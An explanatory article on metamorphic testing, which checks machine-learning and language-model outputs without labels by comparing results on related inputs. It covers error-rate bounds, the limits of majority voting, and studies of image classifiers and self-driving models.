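# Testing machine-learning systems without labels by comparing outputs on related inputs

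## The test oracle problem in machine learning

Testing a program means running it on an input and deciding whether the output is right. Testers call whatever makes that decision a test oracle. It may be a table of known answers, a formal specification, a trusted older version of the program, or a person looking at the screen. For a machine-learning system, the usual oracle is a label, which is the correct answer for an input as recorded by a person or another trusted source. When labels are missing, testers can use metamorphic testing. They run the system on two or more related inputs and check whether the outputs are related in the way that correct outputs would have to be. For example, a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable should give a review the same verdict before and after a typo is fixed, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct verdict.

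### Programs without an oracle

The term "test oracle" goes back to work by William Howden in 1978. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey that draws on 694 publications, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function from a sequence of test activities (what the tester does to the system and then observes) to true or false. The function is partial because an oracle may give no verdict for some tests. They contrast it with the ground truth, an ideal oracle that always gives the right verdict and that nobody has outside trivial cases.

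The oracle problem is the difficulty of testing when no practical or reliable oracle exists. Elaine Weyuker described it in 1982 in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. In a passage that Barr and colleagues quote, Weyuker refers to programs that people write to find an answer, and would not need if they already knew it. *New Visions on Metamorphic Testing after a Quarter of a Century* (Chen and Tse, 2021) gives a more practical definition, under which a program is non-testable if no oracle exists for it or if the oracle takes too long to apply. A program that finds the shortest route through a large network meets the second condition. One could check its answer by measuring every possible route, but *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) points out that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

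When there is no other way to check outputs, a person checks them by hand. Barr and colleagues thought most testing in industry still worked this way when they wrote. Crashes are an exception because a crash is wrong whatever the input was. But a model that mistakes a lorry for a bus doesn't crash and instead returns a well-formed wrong answer.

### Why machine learning makes the problem severe

Programmers write conventional code, at least in principle, to match a description of what it should do. A learned model has no such description. Its decision logic comes from training on data, and may change whenever the data change. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, add that many desired properties of these systems are hard to specify formally. Nobody can write down the exact rule that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, and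 if someone could, they would have little reason to train a model. Requirements for large language models are often even vaguer. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, mention "helpful", "harmless" and "unbiased", which are hard to turn into automated checks.

In place of a specification, developers use labelled examples. Let h be the model, c(x) the true label of an input x, and D the distribution of the inputs that the model will meet in future. Zhang and colleagues define the correctness of the model as the probability that it gets such an input right:

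E(h) = Pr_{x∼D}[h(x) = c(x)]

Future inputs are not available, so testers estimate this quantity from m test inputs x₁, …, x_m with labels y₁, …, y_m:

Ê(h) = (1/m) Σ I(h(x_i) = y_i)

Here I equals 1 when the prediction matches the label and 0 when it does not, so Ê(h) is the share of test inputs that the model gets right. The estimate needs m labels and test inputs that resemble D, both of which can be hard to obtain.

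Labels are expensive, and Zhang and colleagues report that companies usually buy them from third-party labelling firms. The work is slow when judging an answer takes specialist knowledge. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that the cost becomes prohibitive for language models, because their outputs are so sensitive to phrasing, and their failures can be so sparse, that real confidence often requires tests on millions of inputs. Terragni also notes that teams used to have labels for testing because they had to assemble a large labelled set to train their own model, and could hold some of it back. A team that just adds a few examples to a pre-trained model's prompt never assembles such a set, so it usually has no labels to test with.

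Also, test data usually fail to represent future data fully, according to Zhang and colleagues. Terragni makes the same complaint about public benchmarks, which rarely match the setting in which a system will run. For example, a good score on labelled film reviews is weak evidence of how well the same model will handle complaints to an electricity supplier, and those complaints arrive without labels.

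Open-ended tasks may have no single correct output to use as a label. An article has many good summaries, and a test that compares a model's summary word for word with a stored one will reject nearly all of them. Zheng and colleagues list question answering, code synthesis, dialogue and planning an agent's actions as tasks with several acceptable outputs, and Terragni warns that human labellers may disagree about what counts as correct. A bigger budget would ease the shortage of labels without settling which of two good summaries is right. Language models can also give different responses to the same prompt on different runs, so a previously approved answer is a poor reference for a new one. Zheng and colleagues note that responses can vary even when the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), because of effects in the underlying software and hardware.

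### Checking a relation instead of an answer

Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, introduce the method with a program that computes sines. Suppose the program receives the angle 12, in radians, and prints −0.5365. Is that correct? Few people could say offhand. (The true value is −0.53657…, so the output is fine if the program cuts off after four decimals, and wrong in the last place if it rounds.) Trigonometry, however, supplies a fact that holds for every angle:

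sin x = sin(π − x)

The tester therefore runs the program again on π − 12, which is about −8.8584, and compares the two outputs. If the second output is 0.5365, or otherwise differs from the first by more than rounding can explain, at least one of them is wrong. The tester can tell this without knowing the sine of either number.

A pocket calculator is enough to check a program's output for sin(12), but not for Chen and Tse's version of the example, in which the program accepts an angle in degrees to 99 decimal places and returns the sine to as many. Testers can still check that program with the relation sin x = sin(180 − x), where x is in degrees.

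Here, 12 is the source input and π − 12 is the follow-up input. A metamorphic relation connects them. It is a rule that if inputs are related in one way, their correct outputs must be related in another. A source input and its follow-up inputs form a test group, or a test pair if there is only one follow-up. A group whose outputs break the relation is a violation, and the violation rate v is the share of groups that are violations.

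The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues gives the general definition. Let f be the function that returns correct answers, with inputs from a set X and outputs from a set Y. A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of f over n ≥ 2 inputs and their outputs, written as a set R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ. The first k inputs are source inputs. The tester constructs the other n − k from the source inputs and, if necessary, their outputs. In the sine example, n is 2, k is 1, and R contains every (x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂) for which x₂ = π − x₁ implies y₁ = y₂.

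The relation R is a property of f, the function that gives the correct answers, rather than of P, the program under test. The tester derives R from knowledge of the subject, such as sines, routes or the meaning of English sentences, then substitutes P for f and checks whether R still holds. A violation is evidence of a fault in P only if R is true of f.

A theorem guarantees that the relation holds for sines, but with text the tester has to rely on judgement. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a language model that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. The source input is "The movie is good" and the follow-up input is "The movie is excellent". Swapping a word for a synonym with the same sentiment should not change the label, so the relation is f(x₁) = f(x₂). This is an invariance relation, which means the correct answer stays the same; under a difference relation it should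 change. If the model labels the first sentence positive and the second neutral, the pair violates the relation, and the tester can detect this without labelling either sentence.

In this example, "excellent" is stronger praise than "good". With three labels this makes no difference, since both sentences are positive. On a scale of one to five stars, though, the right answer might well go from four to five, and a test that still expected equal outputs would report a violation even if the model rated both sentences correctly. A violation reported when every output in the group is correct is a false alarm. The opposite mistake is a missed error, where a group satisfies the relation but contains a wrong output, as when a model labels both sentences negative.

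Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness for a test oracle D, where D(a) means that the oracle accepts test a and G(a) means that the ground truth does. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so it never accepts a wrong output, and complete if G(a) implies D(a), so it never rejects a right one. A metamorphic relation that holds for all correct answers is complete in this sense, but it is generally not sound, because wrong outputs can satisfy it too.

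In exchange, testers can reuse a relation on every input to which it applies, whereas a label serves only one input. A script can generate the follow-up inputs and compare the outputs. Terragni describes defining a relation as a one-time effort that could support millions of tests.

### Where the method came from

Metamorphic testing was originally a way to get more use out of tests that had passed. Testers usually did not investigate these tests further because they had revealed no fault. In *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) instead assumed that the program had a fault the passed test had missed, and used that test's input and output to construct new inputs that might expose it.

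One of its examples is a program that looks up a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving the list. When the tester searches for 25, the program correctly returns position 6. But the code has a bug that makes it skip one element too many each time the search moves into the upper half. The report's method is to search next for the neighbours of the number just found, in this case 18 and 40, and the program fails to find either. The tester can read the right answers off the list here, so the technique is used only to choose good tests.

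The report's shortest-path example is closer to what the method later became, because the three researchers could offer no practical oracle for it. Suppose the program returns a route from x to y with length p. If links run in both directions, a search from y to x should also give length p. The tester can also pick any point v on the returned route and use the program to find the shortest distances from x to v and from v to y, which should add up to p. The general definition allows follow-up inputs to depend on the program's earlier output so that it covers tests like this one. On a small network, these checks together exposed a fault in the program.

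According to the 2018 review, researchers soon realized that the source test need not have passed. Testers could apply the relation even without knowing that the first output was right, and interest moved to the oracle problem. Segura and colleagues note that parts of the idea were older. Earlier researchers had checked numerical programs against mathematical identities, and fault-tolerant systems had run a program on re-expressed forms of the same input. Metamorphic testing extended this to relations of any type, including inequalities. For example, a search engine should not find more pages after the user adds a keyword.

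Metamorphic testing is easy to confuse with differential testing, which McKeeman (1998) described in *Differential Testing for Software*, drawing on experience with compilers. In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to two or more comparable programs and treats any difference between their results as a possible bug. Metamorphic testing needs only one program, but the tester has to know how the correct answers to different inputs are related.

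## Why disagreement between related outputs reveals an error

Most metamorphic relations take the form of an implication. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write this as follows, where x₁, …, xₙ are the inputs and y₁, …, yₙ are their correct answers:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

P is a condition on the inputs that a person can check, and Q is a condition that the correct answers must meet whenever P holds. The tester knows this relationship without knowing the answers. Suppose a model forecasting the 2026 football World Cup gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning. A team has to get through the group stage to win, so the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through. If it gives only 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and a tester can know this before the tournament begins.

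The reasoning is a short proof by contradiction. Suppose that P holds and that every output of the model h is correct, so h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. Q then holds for the correct answers, and so for the outputs, which equal them. If the tester finds that Q fails for the outputs, at least one output is wrong.

If the inputs do not satisfy the input relation P, comparing their outputs does not show whether the system made an error. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) therefore defines a metamorphic oracle as a check that reports a fault only when the inputs satisfy the input relation and the outputs violate the output relation.

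### Why agreement proves nothing

Outputs that satisfy Q can still be wrong. *GENMORPH* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023), a paper on generating relations automatically, uses the example of a program that squares numbers. Since x² = (−x)², the program should return the same output for 5 and −5. A program that returned 25 and −25 would break the relation. But a program that raised numbers to the fourth power by mistake would return 625 both times, and it would satisfy the relation for every other number too.

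Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, describes the same asymmetry using two experts who take the same test. They cannot both have full marks if they differ on any question, but if all their answers match, they could share any score from zero to full marks.

A single violation shows that a model is inconsistent, but Fluri and colleagues note that proving a model consistent on all inputs is hard for most properties. Even such a proof would not show that the model is correct, just as it does not for the fourth-power program. Measuring how often wrong outputs satisfy a relation in practice requires comparing outputs with labels.

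### Which output is wrong

A tester cannot tell from a violation alone which output is wrong. Cho and colleagues illustrate their method with a failure they found in a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The task was natural language inference, in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and answers "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two are incompatible, and "neutral" otherwise. A paraphrase of the input should get the same answer as the original. GPT-4 answered "neutral" for the original and "entailment" for the paraphrase, so at least one answer was wrong.

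The outputs alone don't show whether the right answer is "neutral", "entailment", or "contradiction", in which case both outputs are wrong. Someone has to read the text to decide. Cho and colleagues judged that "neutral" was right, because the premise gave no evidence that the man was performing, and he could have been playing at home. GPT-4 had therefore made its mistake on the paraphrase. If it had made the mistake on the source input instead, the tester would have seen the same kind of violation.

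Comparing an output with a label raises the same difficulty. If the two differ, at least one is wrong, and testers blame the output because they trust the label. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), which deals with language models that grade other models' work, treats a proposed answer key as another test taker. If the key and the graders conflict, logic alone cannot show which of them is mistaken, and if they all make the same mistake, logic alone cannot detect it.

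A disagreement between two outputs doesn't show what caused the error. A language model's outputs can vary from run to run, so the pair might have disagreed even if the tester had used the same wording twice. At least one of the outputs is still wrong, but the tester would need to run each wording several times before blaming the paraphrase.

### A lower bound on the error rate

Testers can still work out a minimum number of wrong outputs by counting violations. Under an invariance relation, the source and the follow-up have the same correct answer, so each violating pair contains at least one wrong output. Let e_s be the share of source inputs that the model gets wrong, and e_f the share of follow-up inputs that it gets wrong. Every violation requires a wrong source output, a wrong follow-up output or both, so the violation rate v cannot be larger than the two error rates added together:

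v ≤ e_s + e_f

The mean error rate over all the outputs is half of that sum, which gives:

(e_s + e_f)/2 ≥ v/2

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 unlabeled pairs of related inputs and finds that the outputs disagree for 180 pairs. At least one output in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 180 of the 2,000 outputs are wrong, and the mean error rate is at least 9%.

The same inequality applies to two classifiers that receive the same input. AIhub's *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (2022) states it in this form and concludes that the disagreement rate can lie anywhere between zero and twice the test error. The argument only requires two outputs that share one correct answer, so they can come from two models or from one model run on two wordings of an input.

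The bound applies to the average of the source and follow-up error rates, so all 180 wrong outputs could be on follow-up inputs. This matters if the follow-ups are artificial, such as reviews with typos inserted, and the tester mainly wants to know how the model handles ordinary reviews. The true number of errors could also be far higher than 180. If both outputs are wrong in each of the 820 agreeing pairs, and the two outputs in each disagreeing pair are wrong in different ways, then all 2,000 outputs are wrong.

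The minimum of 180 is exact for the pairs the tester ran, but v is only an estimate for other inputs of the same kind. If the tester picked the 1,000 pairs at random, a 95% confidence interval for v runs from about 15.6% to 20.4%. A cautious lower bound on the mean error rate would then be 7.8% rather than 9%.

### What the bound leaves out

For tasks with only two possible answers, such as favourable or unfavourable, there is a simple formula for the gap between v/2 and the mean error rate. Two wrong answers to the same question must then be identical, so a pair in which both outputs are wrong always agrees. This leaves four cases:

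| Source output | Follow-up output | Do they agree? | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | No | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | No | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | 2 |

Let b be the share of pairs in which both outputs are wrong. Each disagreeing pair contributes one wrong output and each of these pairs contributes two, so e_s + e_f = v + 2b. Dividing by two gives:

(e_s + e_f)/2 = v/2 + b

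Platanios, Blum and Mitchell give an equivalent equation for two classifiers in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. The probability that the classifiers agree is 1 − e_i − e_j + 2e_ij, where e_i and e_j are their error rates and e_ij is the probability that both are wrong.

The tester can count v, but cannot separate the pairs that agree on a wrong answer from the pairs that agree on the right one. If 50 of the 1,000 pairs in the example are wrong twice, b is 0.05 and the mean error rate is 14%. If all 820 agreeing pairs are wrong, it is 91%. (With three or more possible answers, a pair can also contain two different wrong outputs. The formula then needs an extra term, equal to half the share of such pairs.)

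An assumption about how errors coincide can narrow this range. In *Co-Validation*, Madani, Pennock and Flake study pairs of two-class classifiers that the same learning method produces from independently drawn training sets. On any given input, the two classifiers' mistakes are therefore independent. They show that the average error rate is then at least (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2, where d is the disagreement rate. For d = 0.18 this gives 10%, slightly above the 9% bound without the assumption. The result does not carry over directly to metamorphic testing, because there a single trained model produces both outputs, and whatever causes it to misclassify a sentence may well cause it to misclassify the paraphrase.

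The worst case is a constant classifier, which returns the same answer whatever the input. A program that calls every film review favourable satisfies every invariance relation on every pair. If half of the reviews are unfavourable, the program is wrong half of the time, yet v is 0 and b accounts for the whole error rate. Madani and colleagues also describe a learner that memorizes its training data and returns a constant for everything else. It would have a low disagreement rate and a low error rate on the training data, but still do badly on new inputs. Difference relations expose the constant classifier. If the tester rewrites a favourable review as an unfavourable one, the correct answer changes but the program's output does not, so the pair is a violation.

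### Groups with more than two inputs

Testers often make several follow-up inputs from one source, such as four paraphrases of a question. Suppose all n inputs in a test group share one correct answer, and the largest set of identical outputs has m members. Correct outputs are identical to one another, so at most m outputs are correct and at least n − m are wrong.

A tester might ask a model for the date of a treaty in five different wordings and get the answers 1648, 1648, 1648, 1659 and 1678. The treaty has only one date, so at least two answers are wrong. If the date is 1659, four are wrong, and if it is 1660, all five are. In general, when n outputs should be the same and the largest group that agrees has m outputs, at least n − m are wrong. For a pair that disagrees, n is 2 and m is 1, so at least one output is wrong.

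The tester can add up the minimum number of wrong outputs in each group. Suppose that among 1,000 groups of five, 700 are unanimous, 200 split four to one, and 100 split three to two. At least 200 × 1 + 100 × 2 = 400 of the 5,000 outputs are wrong, or 8%. Counting one error for each violating group would give only 300, or 6%, because it misses the second error in each three-to-two split.

This method can reveal only a limited number of errors, however bad the model is. If there are k possible answers, the most common one must occur at least n/k times among n outputs that should all agree, so the method can reveal at most n(1 − 1/k) errors. On a two-class task, it cannot show that more than half of the outputs are wrong.

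### Why majority voting needs another assumption

The implication P ⇒ Q does not show that the most common answer is right. In the treaty example, the tester cannot conclude from it that 1648 is correct and the other two answers are errors. If five outputs on a two-class task split three to two, either the two or the three are wrong, and both cases are consistent with the relation. Platanios and colleagues include both cases in their calculations when a set of classifiers splits into two groups.

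The usual justification for voting is the Condorcet Jury Theorem of 1785, as *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) explains in a study of competition mathematics. If each vote is more than 50% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of votes grows. With five independent votes that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if a model answers 80% of questions correctly under every wording and gives the same wrong answer to every wording of the rest, its errors are not independent, and the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many votes there are.

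Real models fall between these two extremes. *Model Capability Dominates* uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, according to *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand votes are equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

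A majority vote can work even when its errors are correlated. *Odds Law* has a theorem about votes that share a cause of error, such as the same training. If each vote is more likely right than wrong in every situation, the majority converges on the truth. But if each vote is more likely wrong than right in some situations, the majority will get those wrong no matter how many votes there are. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) similarly proves that a vote over repeated answers from one language model settles on a wrong answer, as the number of samples grows, when that answer is more probable than the right one. By the same logic, if a model gives the same wrong answer to most wordings of a question, adding paraphrases will only strengthen the majority for that answer.

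Consistent errors are common. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from financial exams and reports, and compared the answer to each question with the answers to three variants of it. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant, so a vote among its answers could not have corrected the error. Adding votes from a different model would not have solved the problem either. Both models made highly consistent errors on 159 of the 4,264 items used to compare them, while about 45 would be expected if their errors were independent.

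The study covers only finance, but work on repeated samples supports the same conclusion. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined 50 sampled answers to each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Ding accepts that voting raises accuracy on average, and agreement was positively but weakly correlated with correctness in all twelve comparisons. But a tester who wants to locate an error needs the vote to be right about one particular group of outputs, not just on average. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as language models get larger, errors that vary from sample to sample become much rarer, while errors that repeat across samples stay as frequent or become more so. If that trend continues, voting will be able to correct a shrinking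 share of the remaining errors.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the majority verdict across several wordings of a question with the answer to the original wording. They tested 13 models on four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions. The majority was more accurate in 8 of the 52 combinations of model and benchmark and less accurate in 39, usually by a few percentage points or less. On the factual benchmarks, they counted votes by grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted), so different wrong answers counted as the same vote, which may make voting look worse than it is.

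Always trusting the answer to the original wording is also unsafe. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of 405 questions correctly in their original wording. The majority verdict was wrong on 5.8% of those correctly answered questions (about 18) and right on 13.5% of the questions the model had originally got wrong (about 13).

### The relation has to be true of the correct answers

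All of these results assume that P ⇒ Q holds for the correct answers. If it does not, a violating group may contain no wrong output, and v/2 is no longer a lower bound on the mean error rate. A false relation can be hard to notice when it holds for most inputs. Ayerdi and colleagues give the example of a program that computes powers, kᵉ. From a few test runs, one might infer that lowering the exponent by one always changes the result. This is true when k is 2 or −128, but 1⁵ and 1⁴ are both 1, so a correct program would violate the relation whenever k is 1.

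Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023), in *Bug or not Bug?*, treat a violation as a sign that a fault is highly probable, not as proof. Their method looks for patterns in the test data that suggest whether a violation comes from a bug or from applying the relation to inputs it does not fit. Fluri and colleagues mostly avoid this ambiguity by using only relations that always hold. They find fewer bugs this way, but every violation they find is a real bug. (They call this soundness, where Barr and colleagues would call it completeness.) The alternative is to use less certain relations as well and have a person examine each violation.

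An invariance relation also requires each question to have a single correct answer. If a question has two acceptable answers, a model can give one to the source and the other to the follow-up without making a mistake. Even with only one correct answer per question, a paraphrase may alter the question enough to change the answer, so the bound has to allow for the share of pairs where this happens.

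## How relations and follow-up inputs are constructed

Before running a metamorphic test, a tester collects source inputs, picks a relation that applies to them, and transforms each source input into one or more follow-up inputs. Scripts can do most of this, but choosing the relation requires knowledge of the task or the program.

### From source input to verdict

Source inputs need no labels, so testers can take them from almost anywhere. Cho and colleagues sampled 1,000 inputs from each of four public language datasets. Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, used random numbers instead, because meaningful data are more predictable and may be less sensitive to faults. Murphy (2008), in *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications*, proposed that software continue testing after release by capturing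 inputs from real use, transforming them, and running the extra tests without the user noticing.

A relation may not apply to every source input. For example, a tester cannot replace an adjective with its opposite in a sentence that has no adjectives. Cho and colleagues' software discards any test group that does not meet the relation's requirements. They treat each input as a pair ⟨i, p⟩, where i is the text and p is the prompt that explains the task to the language model, and they transform only i. If p changed too, a disagreement between outputs might come from the new instructions. When the text has two parts, such as a premise and a hypothesis, they transform the first, the second, and then both, which gives three tests from one relation.

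The tester can usually prepare every input before running the model, but a few relations require its first answer to construct the follow-up input. For example, a tester might ask who wrote *Middlemarch*, receive the answer "Jane Austen", and then ask whether Jane Austen wrote *Middlemarch*. If the second answer is "no", it contradicts the first.

### Kinds of relation

Many relations fit a formula that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use in *DeepRoad*, a paper on testing self-driving software:

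p(f_I(x)) = f_O(p(x))

Here p is the correct program, f_I is the change to the input, and f_O is the matching change to the output. In an invariance relation, f_O leaves the output unchanged. For example, Xie and colleagues point out that shuffling a list of numbers should not affect its standard deviation. But doubling every number should double the standard deviation, so f_O doubles the output. If a tester mirrors a photograph of an empty road, a steering angle of 5 degrees to the left should become 5 degrees to the right.

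Under a difference relation, the tester knows that the answer should change but may not know the new answer. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* (2026) combines both kinds of test. One edit adds a redundant clause stating that all quantities in the problem are exactly as given, so the answer must stay the same. Another edit alters a condition, for example by reversing a comparison or scaling a quantity, so the answer should change. A model that repeats a memorized answer after both edits will pass the first test and fail the second. Difference relations also have exceptions. For example, asking for the shortest of three ropes instead of the longest doesn't change the answer if all three are the same length.

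An ordering relation specifies the direction in which the output should change. For example, replacing "good" with "excellent" should raise a graded sentiment score, or at least not lower it.

*From Principles to Practice*, a paper on AI for satellite imagery, tested whether a model responded in a consistent direction to a vegetation index, which measures plant cover. The model violated this relation in 47.2% of 5,000 pairs, despite strong overall accuracy. The developers then added a rule that forces the outputs to obey the relation. As a result, testers can no longer use the relation to find errors, since even wrong outputs will satisfy it.

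Other relations connect several inputs through logic or sets. If a fake-news detector judges one of two claims false, it should also judge a text that joins them false. In natural language inference, if A implies B and B implies C, the model should not say that A contradicts C. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic Relation Generation*, give the example of a search engine. The results of a search limited to Australian websites should be a subset of the results of the same search without the limit. They also describe a relation with two source inputs and one follow-up, for a program that multiplies matrices:

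A×B + A×C = A×(B + C)

The program computes the two products on the left from the source inputs and the product on the right from the follow-up.

### Relations on the learning algorithm

Testers can also apply metamorphic testing to the program that trains a model. The input is then a training set and an example to classify, and the output is the program's prediction after training. A relation for this program can follow exactly from the algorithm's mathematics, regardless of what the data represent.

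*Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) was an early attempt to classify such relations. Murphy's thesis proposal lists its six categories: adding a constant to numerical values, multiplying them by a constant, permuting the data, reversing their order, removing some data, and adding more.

Xie and colleagues wrote eleven relations for two classifiers. One of these was k-nearest neighbours, which finds the k training examples closest to a new example and predicts the commonest label among them. Suppose a tester multiplies every number in the training set and the new example by 3, then adds 7. The distance between a training example s and the new example a becomes:

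√Σ((3s_j + 7) − (3a_j + 7))² = 3√Σ(s_j − a_j)²

Every distance triples, so the nearest neighbours stay the same and the prediction must too. If the prediction changes, the program has a fault.

Some relations are less safe than they look. Renaming the classes should only rename the prediction, but if two labels are equally common among the neighbours and the program picks whichever comes first in its list, renaming can change which class is predicted.

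Removing a class that the program did not predict can also change the result. Suppose k is 7 and the neighbours' labels are A, A, A, B, B, C and C, so the prediction is A. If the tester deletes every B from the training set, the next two closest examples take their places. If both are Cs, the prediction changes to C by four votes to three, although the program is working correctly.

Xie and colleagues separated relations that a correct program must satisfy from those that users would only expect to hold. Violating a required relation indicates a defect, while violating an expected one may only reveal surprising behaviour. For k-nearest neighbours, five of the eleven relations were not required in general, but the researchers could use them as exact tests by setting k to 1.

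The researchers first tried the relations on Weka, a popular open-source machine-learning package. Its k-nearest-neighbours program satisfied all the necessary relations, but its naive Bayes program, which predicts the class with the highest estimated probability, violated several. One cause was a loss of precision from rounding. Another was that the program added one to the count of every class, so with eight training examples and six possible classes, a class with no examples still received a probability of 1/14. Adding one is a common statistical convention, so violations from this cause may show only that Weka implemented a different version of the algorithm from the one the researchers had in mind.

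Xie and colleagues used mutation testing to measure how many bugs the relations could catch. In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to a program's code to produce faulty copies. The relations caught 19 of 24 faulty copies for k-nearest neighbours and 20 of 26 for naive Bayes. Seven of the eleven undetected copies behaved just like the original program on the inputs and relations used.

A good accuracy score can hide a bug. In one case, the original code added up the squared differences between two examples, one feature at a time, but the faulty copy overwrote the running total at each step, so only the last feature counted. Its error rate on an easy artificial dataset was still just 1.55%, against 0.06% for the original. Permuting the features should not change the output, but in the faulty copy it changed which feature came last, and the relation was violated for 7.67% of the inputs.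 A single test pair would probably have missed the bug, so it helped to have 300 random source inputs.

### The 2018 seeded-bug study

Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues extended this work to a deep neural network in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018). They tested two programs. The first used a support vector machine (SVM), which learns boundaries between classes, to recognize handwritten digits. The second was ResNet, a neural network that sorted colour photographs into ten classes.

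For the SVM they could prove each relation. Its training and predictions depend on the examples only through a function K(x, z), called a kernel, that compares two examples. The simplest kernel multiplies matching features and adds up the products:

K(x, z) = x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ + … + xₙzₙ

Reordering the features of every example in the same way changes the order of the terms in this sum but not its value, so a correct program should return the same class and score. The researchers allowed the score to differ by only 10⁻⁶. Another kernel depends only on the distance between examples, so adding a constant to every feature in every example does not change it.

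Neural networks were harder, because training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step. If a tester swaps the red and blue channels in every training and test image, a network with its weights swapped to match would give exactly the same outputs as before, but training may not find those weights. Dwarakanath and colleagues argued from experiments that training should still find a solution of similar quality, and they checked this on several datasets and types of network. They then retrained each faulty program on all six orderings of the colour channels, and on rotated and transposed images. If the test loss (a measure of prediction error) varied too much between these versions of the data, they counted the bug as caught.

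One training run took about ten hours even on a tenth of the dataset, and the researchers made 392 runs, or 163 days of computing. They fixed the random seed and avoided graphics processors because identical runs on them gave different results.

A mutation tool supplied the bugs. After discarding changes that crashed the program, had no effect or only altered training settings, the researchers had 12 bugs for the SVM program and 16 for ResNet:

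| Program | Seeded bugs | Caught | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| ResNet | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Total | 28 | 20 | 71% |

The total of 71% overstates how well the method detects bugs. The 12 SVM bugs were six bugs that the researchers tested with two kernels, and all six made the program read labels from the wrong column of a file. The 50% for ResNet is a better guide to how well the method detects varied bugs in a neural network.

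None of the relations caught the four bugs that changed ResNet's architecture, probably because a network with the wrong architecture still works, and reordering the colours affects it no more than it affects the intended one. For the same reason, these tests reveal little about whether predictions are right. Dwarakanath and colleagues note that an image and its transformed version should receive the same class even if that class is wrong. A correctly implemented learning algorithm can still learn badly from poor data.

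### Relations on the trained model

To find wrong predictions, testers need relations on the trained model. These usually depend on beliefs about the task, such as the belief that a driver should steer the same way in the rain.

There are exceptions. Dwarakanath and colleagues also tested ResNet by multiplying every pixel value in a test image by a positive constant k. Before classifying an image x, ResNet subtracts its mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ. Multiplying the pixels by k multiplies all three quantities by k, which then cancels:

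(kx − kμ)/(kσ) = (x − μ)/σ

The output should therefore be the same, and the tester can check this without retraining the network. For a network without this first step, the tester would have to assume that a brighter or darker picture still shows the same object.

Simple image transformations change an image's geometry or appearance by a fixed rule. DeepTest, an earlier tool for testing self-driving software, shifted and distorted road images with affine transformations (such as rotation, scaling and shearing) and added blur, fog or rain with filters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues objected that these images looked unrealistic. For example, DeepTest drew rain as lines over a clear picture, but real rain also wets the camera and blurs the image. If a model fails on such a picture, the tester cannot easily tell whether a fault in the model or the unrealistic picture caused the failure.

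DeepRoad instead generates bad-weather images with neural networks trained on real ones. The training data combined ordinary driving images from a public dataset with 1,000 YouTube frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain. The images did not have to show the same road in different weather. One network encodes an image as a list of numbers that describes the scene, and a second uses those numbers to draw the scene in different weather. A third is trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, while the second is trained to produce images that the third classifies as real. Training also favors results in which an image converted to snow and back closely matches the original, which helps preserve the layout of the road.

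The relation is that the steering angle should stay about the same when the weather changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested three models from a public self-driving competition and counted the images for which the angle changed by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, there were 11,635 violations in snow for a model named Autumn, 4,839 for Chauffeur and 334 for Rwightman, and 5,279, 710 and 656 in rain. Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above Rwightman in the competition, so good results on the original images did not guarantee stability in bad weather.

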